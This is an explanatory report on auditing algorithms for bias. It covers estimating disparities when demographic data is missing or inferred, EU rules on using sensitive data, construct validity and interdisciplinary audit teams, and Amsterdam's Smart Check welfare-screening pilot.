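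Some people don't answer questions about group membership. Only 0.17% of pymetrics applicants chose "prefer not to say" for gender, so most of the missing data probably comes from questions that employers didn't allow or applicants skipped.

### When refusal depends on the result

Suppose an employer tells 1,000 applicants from each of two racial groups whether they got an interview, then asks them their race. In group A, 60% of both successful and rejected applicants answer. In group B, 60% of successful applicants answer, but only 30% of rejected applicants do.

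| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 500 | 400 |
| Selected and answered | 300 | 240 |
| Rejected | 500 | 600 |
| Rejected and answered | 300 | 180 |
| True selection rate | 50% | 40% |
| Selection rate among those who answered | 50% | 57% |

The employer selected group B at a lower rate, but among the people who answered, group B's selection rate was higher. A low response rate wouldn't have caused this on its own. If 30% of group B had answered regardless of the result, the auditor would have had fewer cases but roughly the right selection rate. Collecting more responses doesn't help if people's likelihood of answering still depends on their result in the same way.

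*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) examines this problem by removing race and sex labels from complete data, sometimes at random and sometimes not. How the labels go missing changes both the disparity an audit reports and the remedy it supports. An audit report should therefore give response rates by outcome as well as overall.

Auditors have four main ways to deal with missing data.

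| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary self-report | People's own answers | The group of each person who answers | People who answer may differ from those who don't |
| Linkage to official records | Names or other identifiers, and a register that includes the characteristic | The recorded group of each person matched | Few registers include race, and none covers everyone |
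| Inference from name and address | Surname, address and census tables | A probability for each racial or ethnic group | Errors can be related to the outcome |
| Third party or encrypted computation | Data from any of the other methods | Results for whole groups | Errors in the data remain, and the parties might collude |

### Self-report and official records

Self-report is the most direct method, and the only practical one for many characteristics, such as religion or sexual orientation. LinkedIn tried to correct its 6% sample statistically for differences between members who answered and those who didn't. Osoba and colleagues report that the corrected estimates showed the correct direction of bias, but that its size was hard to establish. LinkedIn would also have had to repeat the correction for every system it tested.

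Surveying a small random sample with persistent follow-up is usually better than sending everyone an optional form. In the benefits example, an independent interviewer could contact the 4,000 randomly chosen claimants, explain that the officers handling their claims won't see the answers, and then ask about race and disability.

Auditors can avoid asking people again by linking their records to a dataset that includes group membership. North Carolina's public voter file includes names and self-reported race, and Xin and colleagues combined the records of about 1.85 million voters with car insurance prices. Because they didn't have anyone's actual bill, they gave each voter the average price for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same postcode. An employer could match its applicants to such a file by name and address, but would miss anyone who isn't registered to vote and could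 confuse people who share a name. Many official records can't be used this way because they don't include race. The US tax authority, for example, doesn't collect it.

### Inference from surname and address

The usual American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers developed to study racial disparities in care. It combines two census tables, one showing the racial breakdown of people with each surname and the other showing where members of each group live:

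P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(place | group)

The first term on the right is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group. The second is the share of the group's members who live in that place. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the auditor multiplies the two terms for each group and divides each product by the sum of the products.

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to a particular group, and members of that group are three times as likely as other people to live in the applicant's district. The products are

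the group: 0.4 × 3 = 1.2

everyone else: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

so the probability that the applicant belongs to the group is 1.2 ÷ (1.2 + 0.6) = 67%. In a real example from *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), someone called Diaz in one Californian postcode has an 81% probability of being Hispanic and a 13% probability of being White.

The formula assumes that surname and place are unrelated within each group. This isn't quite true, partly because the groups are so broad. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, point out that an Asian American called Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States. The census also often undercounts minorities, and its surname files leave out many of their rarer names, according to *Observing Context Improves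 Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024).

BISG also can't identify disability or religion, and its tables are useless outside the United States. It wouldn't have helped with the pymetrics data, because the researchers didn't have applicants' names.

### Assigning people to the likeliest group

Auditors often use the probabilities to assign each person to the most likely group. When Xin and colleagues did this in North Carolina, using first names as well, they labelled 32% of Black voters as White. Such errors matter most when they are related to the outcome.

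*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. A richer neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and a poorer one has 30 from A and 70 from B. A lender approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one. The true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 points. But an auditor who can see only addresses will label everyone in the richer neighbourhood A and everyone in the poorer one B, and will report a gap of 100 points.

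The alternative is to count each person partly in every group, in proportion to the probabilities:

group's estimated approval rate = sum of (probability × outcome) ÷ sum of probabilities

where the outcome is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. Each resident of the richer neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a person in group A and 0.3 in group B, and the reverse applies in the poorer one. The estimated rates are then 70% and 30%, which is exactly right.

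It works here because the lender treats neighbours alike. Suppose instead that the lender approves 80% of A and 60% of B in the richer neighbourhood, and 40% of A and 20% of B in the poorer one.

| Lender's behaviour | True gap | Gap using the likeliest group | Gap using probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats neighbours alike | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Favours group A within each neighbourhood | 36 points | 48 points | 19 points |

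The estimate based on probabilities now misses almost half of the gap. Everyone in a neighbourhood has the same probability of belonging to group A, so the calculation can't show that the lender prefers A's members to neighbours outside the group. An auditor looking for discrimination particularly needs to find differences in treatment between neighbours.

Tests on real data show errors in both directions. McCartan and colleagues compared the rates at which White and Black voters in North Carolina registered as Democrats. The true gap was 54.6 percentage points, but the estimate using the probabilities was 24.1. Their own method gave 48.5. It assumes that surname has no further connection with the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share other recorded characteristics. That would be a poor assumption for an employer who reacts to names, which the résumé experiments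 test for.

Using self-reported race, Xin and colleagues found that Black voters faced car insurance prices $2.66 a month higher than White voters did. When they instead assigned voters to their most likely racial group, the gap rose to $3.42. Mislabelling mixed the groups, which by itself would have reduced the gap to $1.71. But both the labels and the prices depended on postcode, which more than offset this reduction.

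These errors have legal consequences. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in a 2013 case that cost the car lender Ally $98 million, and critics argued that the method exaggerated disparities. Auditors who must infer race should generally use the probabilities, because the resulting error is easier to predict. They should also compare the result with self-reports from a random sample, and be suspicious of a finding of no disparity.

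### A third party or encrypted computation

An auditor needs totals for each group, not anyone's individual race. He and colleagues, whose team included staff from the Spanish job site InfoJobs, designed a system that gives employers only the totals:

1. The job site sends each candidate to a page run by an independent organisation, such as a research centre, which asks for their group.
2. The organisation turns the answer into a number, say 3, and adds a random number, say 58. The employer stores 61 and the organisation stores −58, then deletes the original answer. Neither number reveals anything by itself.
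3. If a candidate refuses, the organisation creates a dummy entry in the same way, so the employer can't tell who answered.
4. The two computers exchange scrambled values and calculate, for example, each group's selection rate. Neither can see an individual's answer during the calculation.

On artificial data, the results matched those of an ordinary calculation. A demonstration on InfoJobs' systems processed about 1.78 million applications in 46 minutes, fast enough for regular checks. But candidates have to trust the organisation, which briefly sees their answers. The protection also fails if the organisation and the employer combine their numbers.

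Encryption also doesn't stop candidates from refusing to provide their data. He and colleagues recommend asking candidates after they learn the result, so that they feel less pressure to agree. This makes consent more genuine, but rejected candidates may be less willing to answer. The team acknowledges that nobody knows how hiring results affect people's willingness to share their data.

LinkedIn already uses encrypted computation to check its ranking systems. One team estimates members' race by combining BISG with self-reports. It changes about 5% of the self-reports at random so that nobody can be sure an individual's answer is real. Another team holds the ranking results. Software matches the two sets of records under encryption and reveals only the figures for each group.

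Osoba and colleagues report that tests of two systems found no statistically significant disparity in either. This is only mildly reassuring, because LinkedIn tests for a disparity by checking whether the groups' confidence intervals overlap, and intervals can overlap even when a direct test would find a significant difference. The tests also excluded residents of some states because of local privacy laws. Both teams work for LinkedIn, so outsiders have to trust the company to keep them separate.

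### The EU rule on sensitive data

The EU's AI Act originally allowed only providers (developers) of "high-risk" systems, which include hiring tools, to use sensitive data to look for bias. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) links this permission to providers' duty to examine training, validation and testing data. An employer that wanted to use sensitive data to check a tool already in use needed another legal basis.

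The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that rule with a new Article 4a, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. It extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. They may use sensitive data "exceptionally" and only where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias that is likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. All of these conditions apply:

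- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects it with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
- It controls and documents access, which only authorised people bound by confidentiality may have.
- The data are "not transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties".
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
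- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

The new permission doesn't require those who gain it to look for bias. It also doesn't clearly cover developers who want to monitor a high-risk system after selling it, because the wording for those developers still refers to their duty to examine datasets.

The ban on access by other parties complicates independent audits, because an employer that relies on Article 4a can't simply send applicants' ethnicity to an outside auditor. The system developed by He and colleagues relies instead on candidates' consent under the GDPR, so it may avoid the ban, but regulators and courts have not yet settled how the two sets of rules interact.

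### Is collecting the data too dangerous?

Some people object to collecting sensitive data even for a good purpose. A list of employees' religions compiled for an audit could leak, or a later manager could use it to discriminate. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that these harms fall hardest on the people an audit is meant to protect, and that they grow as an organisation collects more data and keeps it longer. Inferring group membership doesn't remove the danger, because it can label people, possibly wrongly, who chose not to disclose that information.

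In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the EU's data protection authorities supported in principle a wider permission to use sensitive data for bias testing, because undetected bias may harm many more people than using the data would. But they warned of abuse, and objected that the draft of Article 4a required only that such use be "necessary". The final text restored "strictly necessary".

The safeguards proposed in response are to collect as little data as possible, encrypt it, publish only group results and delete individual records soon afterwards. LinkedIn also refuses to run tests on very small populations, since a result for three people could reveal something about each of them. These measures answer much of the objection to a single audit, which doesn't need a permanent list of anyone's race or religion. But minimum group sizes exclude the smallest minorities from the results,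 and once an organisation has deleted the records, nobody can check its calculations.

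## What do social scientists, lawyers and affected people add?

Even an auditor who knows every applicant's race, sex and disability can learn little from comparing groups if the tool's scores don't measure what its owner thinks they do. Developers usually have to use proxies for qualities such as merit, risk or need. Social scientists have long experience in testing proxies, because they also need them to study intelligence or social class. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues that computer scientists mostly test how well a model predicts data it hasn't seen, which leaves the choice of proxy unexamined.

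Jacobs and Wallach use "construct" for a quality that nobody can observe directly and "operationalisation" for the method of measuring it. One of their examples is the software behind Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. The software calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages they received in a rolling month that began when they applied. If an employer paid someone £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April, the claimant could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit. The arithmetic was correct, but it relied on the assumption that a month of deposits equals a month of wages. A welfare adviser could have pointed out that it often doesn't.

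### Is a "good employee" someone like the current staff?

Jacobs and Wallach first ask whether a measure is reliable. If someone hasn't changed, measuring them again should give a similar result. In one example they cite, a model of teacher effectiveness gave a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience a score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

"Measurement and Fairness" divides construct validity into seven aspects. Its cases come from schools, courts and health care, but the same tests apply to a hiring tool that scores applicants by their resemblance to current staff, as the pymetrics models did.

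| Aspect of validity | Question about the hiring tool | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible to people who know the job? | Admired staff from a rival firm score near the bottom |
| Content | Does resemblance cover what makes someone good at the job, and nothing else? | Some current staff owe their jobs to family connections |
| Convergent | Do the scores agree with a trusted measure of performance? | High scorers do no better on a work sample that strangers mark |
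| Discriminant | Do the scores follow something they shouldn't? | Scores rise with the cost of an applicant's school |
| Predictive | Do the scores predict relevant outcomes that the developer didn't use? | New recruits with high scores make as many mistakes as the rest |
| Hypothesis | Do the scores fit what researchers already know about good employees? | Relevant experience makes no difference to the score |
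| Consequential | What happens when employers act on the scores? | Staff become more alike with each round of hiring, and the next model learns from them |

The tool is weakest on content validity. Current staff are people the firm chose and who stayed, so resemblance to them reflects past managers' preferences as well as ability. A model could identify current staff perfectly without predicting who would do the job well. This is why Jacobs and Wallach separate predictive validity from the usual test on unseen data, which would only show that the model recognises more people like the staff.

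Agreement between two measures can also mislead if both have the same flaw. COMPAS scores would probably match those of other tools that count arrests as crimes. A hiring tool's scores may match performance ratings because the same managers chose the staff and wrote the ratings. The same caution applies when models grade other models' answers, a practice that *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) examines using Jacobs and Wallach's framework.

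A statistician could run most of these tests, but the social scientist suggests what else the score might be measuring and where to find independent evidence.

Fairness is a construct too, and people disagree about what it means. Jacobs and Wallach argue that ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about what fairness is, not just about how to measure it. Jacobs and Wallach want such disputes argued openly as disputes about values, because most people affected by a tool can't take part in an argument about formulas.

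### Five errors of abstraction

Programmers learn to describe a system by its inputs and outputs and to ignore everything around it. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five "traps" that follow from applying this habit to fairness.

The framing trap is to examine only part of the system that produces the outcome. Suppose a tool recommends detaining 30 of 100 Black defendants and 30 of 100 White defendants. Judges reject three of the recommendations for Black defendants and ten of those for White defendants, and otherwise follow the tool, so they detain 27 Black and 20 White defendants. The developer's promise of equal rates is true only of the tool's recommendations.

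The portability trap means moving a tool to a setting where its assumptions no longer hold. Programmers value reusable code, and may use the same method to predict loan defaults, reoffending and poor job performance. Selbst and colleagues compare this with generators that French engineers designed for West Africa. The generators failed because the engineers hadn't considered how villagers would share them or pay for the electricity.

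Lawyers are most useful for avoiding the formalism trap, which is mistaking a formula for the whole of a social or legal idea. Some computer scientists turned the four-fifths rule into a measure and named it "disparate impact", but the legal doctrine covers more than that ratio. Even if an employer shows that a test is related to the job, the worker can still argue that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that discriminated less. An auditor who knows this will test alternative models as well as calculate the ratio.

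The ripple effect trap is to overlook how people change their behaviour in response to a tool. COMPAS drew partly on a questionnaire that asked defendants how many of their friends had been arrested. Some defendants may lie once they understand how a court will use the answer, and the model's scores will then mean something different.

Finally, the solutionism trap is to assume that the answer must be software. Before building a tool to decide whom to detain before trial, a government could consider releasing people charged with non-violent crimes. Selbst and colleagues recommend checking for this trap first and the framing trap last. If the tool is already in use, an auditor can report whether anyone considered a non-software alternative.

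Selbst and colleagues accept that no team can model a whole society, and suggest including at least one social element alongside the technical ones. They argue from theory and past cases, and don't test whether teams that look for the traps they describe build fairer systems.

### Joining an ethical review to a bias test

Hasan, Brown and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments*, describe a way to put this into practice, based on four years of work for clients of the consultancy BABL AI. They combine a broad review of possible harms with a technical bias test:

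1. The team and the client agree which algorithms and datasets to examine, and what to publish.
2. The team lists as many possible harms as it can, from research, press reports and interviews with users, developers and support staff. It doesn't yet judge how serious they are.
3. It ranks the harms by multiplying the size of each by its likelihood, and does the same for the closest alternative without AI.
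4. The team and the client add any tests that the review has shown to be necessary, then fix the scope.
5. The team runs the bias test and uses the results to revise the ranking and write its recommendations.

The ranking depends heavily on who judges how severe each harm is. Suppose the reviewers of the benefits tool expect it to cause 50 missed rent payments and four evictions per 10,000 claims. If they rate the severity of a missed payment as 6 and an eviction as 60, multiplying frequency by severity gives 300 for missed payments and 240 for evictions, so missed payments rank first. If claimants persuade them to rate an eviction as 120, evictions score 480 and rank first. The statistician can estimate how often each harm will occur, but people who have faced eviction know more about how severe the harms are.

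Besides fixing the scope in advance, Hasan and colleagues recommend that the people who assemble the data not also run the test, because adding or removing a few records can change the result when the groups are small. Their own team was too small for this, so they approved the dataset in advance and required a new, documented discussion before anyone could change it.

They credit the team's mix of backgrounds, which included philosophy, law, human rights, statistics and machine learning, but their evidence is their own experience. Confidentiality agreements prevented them from describing real assessments. They report no data on whether clients' systems improved, and they earn their living from this kind of work.

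### Who does what

No agreed standard sets out how an audit team should divide the work. For the benefits-screening tool, it could look like this:

| | Setting the scope | Checking the data | Testing | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | Works out which questions the data can answer and how many cases each needs | Counts missing and doubtful records by group | Calculates accuracy and errors for each group | States how uncertain each result is |
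| Benefits officer (domain expert) | Explains how overpayments arise | Explains the codes in the case files | Looks for common causes among wrongly flagged claims | Says which remedies staff could carry out |
| Social scientist | Finds out what officials and claimants mean by "risk" | Tests whether the training label measures overpayment or past suspicion | Watches officers use the scores | Sets out possible causes of each disparity |
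| Lawyer | Lists the protected groups and the agency's duties | Establishes the legal basis for using data on race and disability | Asks for tests of less discriminatory alternatives | Identifies the disparities that the agency must justify |
| Claimants | Describe what a paused payment does to them and rate the harm | Comment on the wording of questions about race and disability | Check the letters and make test appeals | Read the draft and add a response |
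| **What the team hands on** | Questions, measures and limits | A fixed dataset and its history | All results, including inconclusive ones | Verdicts, questions for the minister and dissenting views |

The members need to talk to each other throughout, because one member's finding often gives another something to investigate. Suppose the statistician finds that the tool wrongly flags migrants more often than other claimants. The benefits officer notices that many of these migrants work for employment agencies that issue payslips late. A claimant explains that the benefits agency's letter requests a document these employers don't provide. The social scientist can then check whether late paperwork was recorded as overpayment in the training data, and the lawyer can check whether the benefits agency could justify treating it that way.

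How to settle a disagreement depends on what it is about. If the officer and the statistician disagree about why the tool flags certain claims, they can read 50 of the files. A disagreement about the law calls for written advice, which another lawyer can challenge. Disagreements about values are harder to settle. Under the audit's scope, the tool fails if the median pause exceeds 14 days in any group, but claimants might want a limit of seven. More data wouldn't settle that, and the professionals would outnumber the claimants in a vote.

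The team should instead put both positions to an official with the authority to choose, before anyone sees the results. A log would record the question, each side's reasons, the decision, its date and the official's name. If the official chooses 14 days because investigations usually take nine working days, the published report should state the choice, that reason and the claimants' objection so that readers can judge for themselves.

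### The evidence on mixed teams

In the survey for *Who Audits the Auditors?*, more than three quarters of respondents said that a good audit needs both technical review and a qualitative assessment of risk. In practice, technical checks are more common. Over three quarters of auditors said they checked accuracy and fairness on sample data, while about half said they looked at systems for reporting harm or appealing against decisions.

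*Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of how people in different jobs work together. It draws on 17 interviews and five workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies. Participants included data scientists, designers, product managers, engineers and two "subject matter experts", but there was no separate category for lawyers.

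Engineers tended to judge fairness by a model's outputs, while designers and product managers knew what worried customers but not how to turn it into a test. Some participants had worked around this. One product manager used regular team meetings to review the model's false positives and false negatives for each use of the product. A data scientist in health care worked with user researchers on a glossary that explained fairness measures through real situations.

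This work often depended on a few volunteers. Participants described writing training materials in their spare time and watching engineers walk out of meetings. One engineer, a woman of colour, felt uncomfortable lecturing colleagues on why fairness mattered. All the participants had worked on fairness and were willing to talk about it, so they are probably more committed than their colleagues. Of 42 people who answered a second call for workshop participants, only six took part. The study explains how mixed teams fail or cope, but it did not measure whether their products were fairer.

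*Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025) is based on interviews with nine practitioners, supplemented by documents. The practitioners said that technical corrections alone can't make AI fair, and described organisations that put speed ahead of ethical reflection. Nine interviews can show that some practitioners hold these views and why, but not how common the views are or whether more diverse participation would have led to fairer systems.

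*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) is the strongest study of whether it matters who builds a system. In this experiment, about 400 machine learning engineers wrote algorithms to predict people's maths scores from biographical details on a job application. Most of the engineers were on a university training course, and the rest were freelancers. Each algorithm made predictions for 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew, producing 8.2 million predictions in all. The researchers also tested whether changing only a person's recorded gender changed the prediction.

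The engineers were randomly assigned to four groups. The first received training data that left out some kinds of people, as real data often does, and the second received data without this problem. The third received the flawed data and a reminder about bias, and the fourth received the same data and reminder, plus a short, plain guide to correcting the data.

Most of the bias came from the flawed data. About a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers who had it working harder. The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical guide did reduce bias, but most didn't follow it, and the algorithms from the group given the guide were worse than those from engineers given only the reminder. This is some evidence against hiring an expert to write guidance and leaving the engineers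 to apply it.

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of unconscious gender bias wrote less biased code. Only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, so the study provides little evidence about those groups. But it counts against the simple idea that programmers in a more diverse group will each write fairer software.

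Diversity helped in another way. Two men's prediction errors tended to be more alike than a man's and a woman's, so averaging predictions from both sexes gave better results. If each programmer's errors have variance σ² and the correlation between them is ρ, the variance of the averaged error is

σ² × (1 + ρ) ÷ 2

With an illustrative correlation of 0.9, averaging reduces the variance by only 5%, compared with 25% at a correlation of 0.5. Averaging can't remove a mistake that everyone makes, though. If flawed data leads every programmer to underrate women by five points, the average will also be five points too low for them. The researchers combined the predictions of people who had worked separately, so they didn't observe what happens when a team argues.

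In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) had 27 randomly formed pairs of software engineering students rank 24 proposed features for a loan-approval system, some of them unfair. The 13 pairs in which at least one student identified as LGBTQIA+ rejected unfair features more consistently than the other 14 and made fewer mistakes about fairness, though both groups generally favoured fair features.

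The result is suggestive at best. The researchers decided after the task to compare pairs by sexual orientation, because this gave two groups of similar size. Other differences between the students may explain the result, and the researchers used descriptive statistics, which can't rule out chance in a sample this small. *The role of team diversity in AI systems development* (2026) similarly reports that diverse teams are better placed to consider a system's wider social effects.

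None of these studies varied the team's disciplines, and we found no study from 2025 or 2026 that compares audits by mixed teams with audits by purely technical ones. The case for including a social scientist or a lawyer is therefore based on known failures that their methods could have caught, such as the health-cost algorithm, rather than on a measured difference in results.

### Audits by ordinary users

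Users sometimes notice faults that experts have missed. After users complained about how Twitter's software cropped photographs, the company published the code in 2021 and offered cash prizes to people who could demonstrate bias. In one study, people with disabilities reviewed pictures from image generators and found that the software tended to show disabled people in wheelchairs, looking sad, lonely and inactive. An auditor who only counted how often disabled people appeared would have missed this.

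In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to make such audits more systematic. They began by watching 11 people, aged 18 to 80, look for bias in the image generator Stable Diffusion. One asked for "An African man and his car", then added "in the U.S." and "in Africa" to see what changed. Most participants didn't draw on their own lives until the researchers suggested it, although they found more to say about places and jobs they knew. Inviting affected people may therefore achieve little without some guidance.

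The researchers then built a system that lets users compare images side by side, discuss them and file structured reports. Forty-five people used it for three weeks, and ten industry practitioners examined the results. The practitioners found the reports useful and could imagine using the system in their own work, which is encouraging but doesn't show that anyone fixed a model.

Reports from volunteer users are best for discovering what to test. The volunteers choose their own prompts and report what strikes them, so an auditor can't use their reports to estimate how often a fault occurs. A statistician has to follow up with a planned sample to estimate that.

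This kind of audit also requires a system that people can try themselves. Anyone can type a request into an image generator, but a benefits claimant never sees the screening tool and usually can't tell whether it caused a delay. Claimants can still describe what happened to them, as in the division of work above, but few auditors seem to ask. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, 19 of 46 auditors said that involving the people most at risk was critical, but only two linked to documents showing they had done so. Confidentiality may have kept some of the others from sharing evidence.

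Involvement can also vary widely. The credits of the ACLU of Washington's *Algorithmic Equity Toolkit*, a guide for community-led audits, list 17 key contributors, including computer scientists, a sociologist and civil liberties staff. Most of the community organisations, such as the Northwest Immigrant Rights Project and Black Lives Matter Seattle-King County, are listed separately, among those who gave feedback.

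### Cost, vague standards and consultation without power

A mixed team costs more than a single statistician and takes longer. Auditors in the same survey ranked cost among their two biggest barriers. Jacobs and Wallach acknowledge that testing validity can take a lot of time, but argue that skipping it risks creating a world nobody wants. That argument won't help a manager with a fixed budget, but some checks take little time or money. Reading the definition of a training label may take an afternoon, and if the label records past suspicion, the agency can stop before it pays for anything else.

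Organisations can also save time by adding fairness questions to reviews they already do. One data scientist in the 2023 interviews had repeatedly failed to get a fairness checklist adopted, until a colleague suggested adding its questions to a privacy form that every product team had to complete. The data scientist doubted that this would last without proper funding.

Cowgill and colleagues' results suggest a stronger objection: if flawed data cause most of the bias, an agency might do better to spend the money on data, such as the random sample of 4,000 claims, than on another adviser. This is probably right for a small budget. But someone has to recognise that the data are flawed, which the researchers in the experiment already knew. An agency could pay a social scientist for a few days at the start, then spend most of the remaining money on the sample.

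Vague criteria are a problem here too. Construct validity is a matter of degree, so a company could write a reassuring paragraph under each of the seven headings and declare success. The team can make this harder by stating in advance what result would count against the tool, as in the hiring table. Some companies also give each product a fairness score. A product manager who scored models from 1 to 10 found that engineers "just don't like low scores", but others who used scores this way said they left out much of what fairness means.

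The most serious objection is that organisations consult people and then ignore them. An internal audit lead at a social media company described workshops full of sticky notes, and had "never seen any of that translate into model and into code". Consultation of this kind wastes people's time and may lend a bad system credibility. Affected people need specific powers, such as a say in the limits before testing, a written answer to each objection and the right to publish a dissent. These fall short of a veto, which many agencies would refuse because elected officials are responsible for the policy. (The next section includes Amsterdam's consultation of its Participation Council about a welfare model.)

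Selbst and colleagues warn that researchers tend to hear from groups that already have a connection to them or a public voice. Two claimants on an audit team can't represent everyone who receives housing benefit, and those with the least secure housing may be the least able to attend meetings. The agency could invite claimants at random from its records, pay them for their time and interview others by telephone. It would still miss people who never applied because they were afraid of being investigated.

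## Why can a system that passed its tests be biased in use?

Amsterdam's welfare department tested a screening model for bias, compared it with its own caseworkers, consulted benefit recipients and corrected the worst fault it found. When the city then tried the model on real applicants, it appeared to disadvantage different groups from those it had disadvantaged in testing. Outsiders can follow what happened because the city was unusually open. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how officials gave journalists the model and its documentation, then ran the journalists' tests on personal data that privacy law barred the city from sharing.

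### The model and its critics

The city began work on the model, called Smart Check, in 2019. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), caseworkers read every application for benefits and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check would take over the caseworkers' first screening. The city hoped for fewer investigations, with more of them uncovering errors, and projected that it would save €2.4 million a year.

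Data scientists trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of recorded addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. An application that scored above 0.56 went to the investigations department. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry explains that one employee would then confirm that the case merited investigation, a second would investigate and a third would make the decision.

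The city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, told the city in March 2022 to stop. The council argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate. It also called the use of year of birth discriminatory, according to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam. The developers responded by removing age and some other inputs, but they carried on with the project, which the council had no power to stop.

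### What the tests found

The city had the first version score applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures for this version, which support different conclusions.

| Original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
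|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse on the first three measures and better on the last. The city chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

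To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data, which means making some past cases count for more than others. In the standard version of the method, each case gets the weight

weight = (group's share of all cases × label's share of all cases) ÷ share of cases with both

Suppose 500 of 1,000 past cases merited investigation. People with a non-Western nationality account for 200 of the 1,000 cases, and 120 of those 200 merited investigation. Each of those 120 cases gets a weight of (0.2 × 0.5) ÷ 0.12 = 0.83, and each of the other 80 gets 1.25. Once the remaining 800 cases are weighted by the same method, the model learns from data in which exactly half of each group, by weight, merited investigation.

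In tests, the correction nearly eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But the correction widened the gap between parents and people without children, which the city had not looked for, and it did not reduce the gap between men and women.

*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) shows how reweighting can move mistakes from one group to another. It uses 3,000 simulated datasets in which some groups had a condition more often than others. When the group with the higher rate was also a minority, the share of its cases that the model missed rose by 6 percentage points after reweighting. That increase accounted for about three quarters of the apparent gain in fairness, and overall accuracy barely changed. In a welfare check, a missed case spares someone an investigation,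 so the correction harms those in the other group whom the model now flags more often.

### The pilot

The live pilot ran from April to July 2023 according to the register, or into August according to other accounts. The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The table shows whom each method was more likely to flag wrongly.

| | By nationality | By sex |
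|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch, by 30%; non-Western, nearly twice as likely | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model in tests | Almost equal | Men, about as before |
| Corrected model in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

In the pilot, Smart Check's mistakes fell on the same groups as the caseworkers' did. The model also led to more investigations, but Lighthouse Reports found that these were barely more likely than before to be warranted. The city's research platform reports instead that the model appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports worked from counts of right and wrong flags, while the platform gives no figures. The two accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot, which a direct comparison would require. The claim that Smart Check beat the caseworkers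 in live use is therefore unproven.

### Which differences are firm?

The published ratios come without group sizes or confidence intervals, but the z-test described earlier shows roughly which could be due to chance. If the original model wrongly flagged 10% of Western and 20% of non-Western applicants, about 100 people in each group would make the gap significant, so that bias was very probably real. The gap between 13.7% and 17.7% would need about 640 people in each group to be significant. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of women, a rate 14% higher for men would be 11.4%, and that gap would need about 3,700 people of each sex, more than the whole training set contained.

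The reversal in the pilot is less certain than most accounts suggest. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of men, a rate 22% higher for women gives a z of 1.4, which chance could easily produce. If it wrongly flagged 20% of men, z is 2.1, just past the usual threshold for statistical significance. In its own evaluation, the city called the bias analysis inconclusive. Officials also could not reproduce their original split between training and test data, and some results for the corrected model differed from those in the city's bias report.

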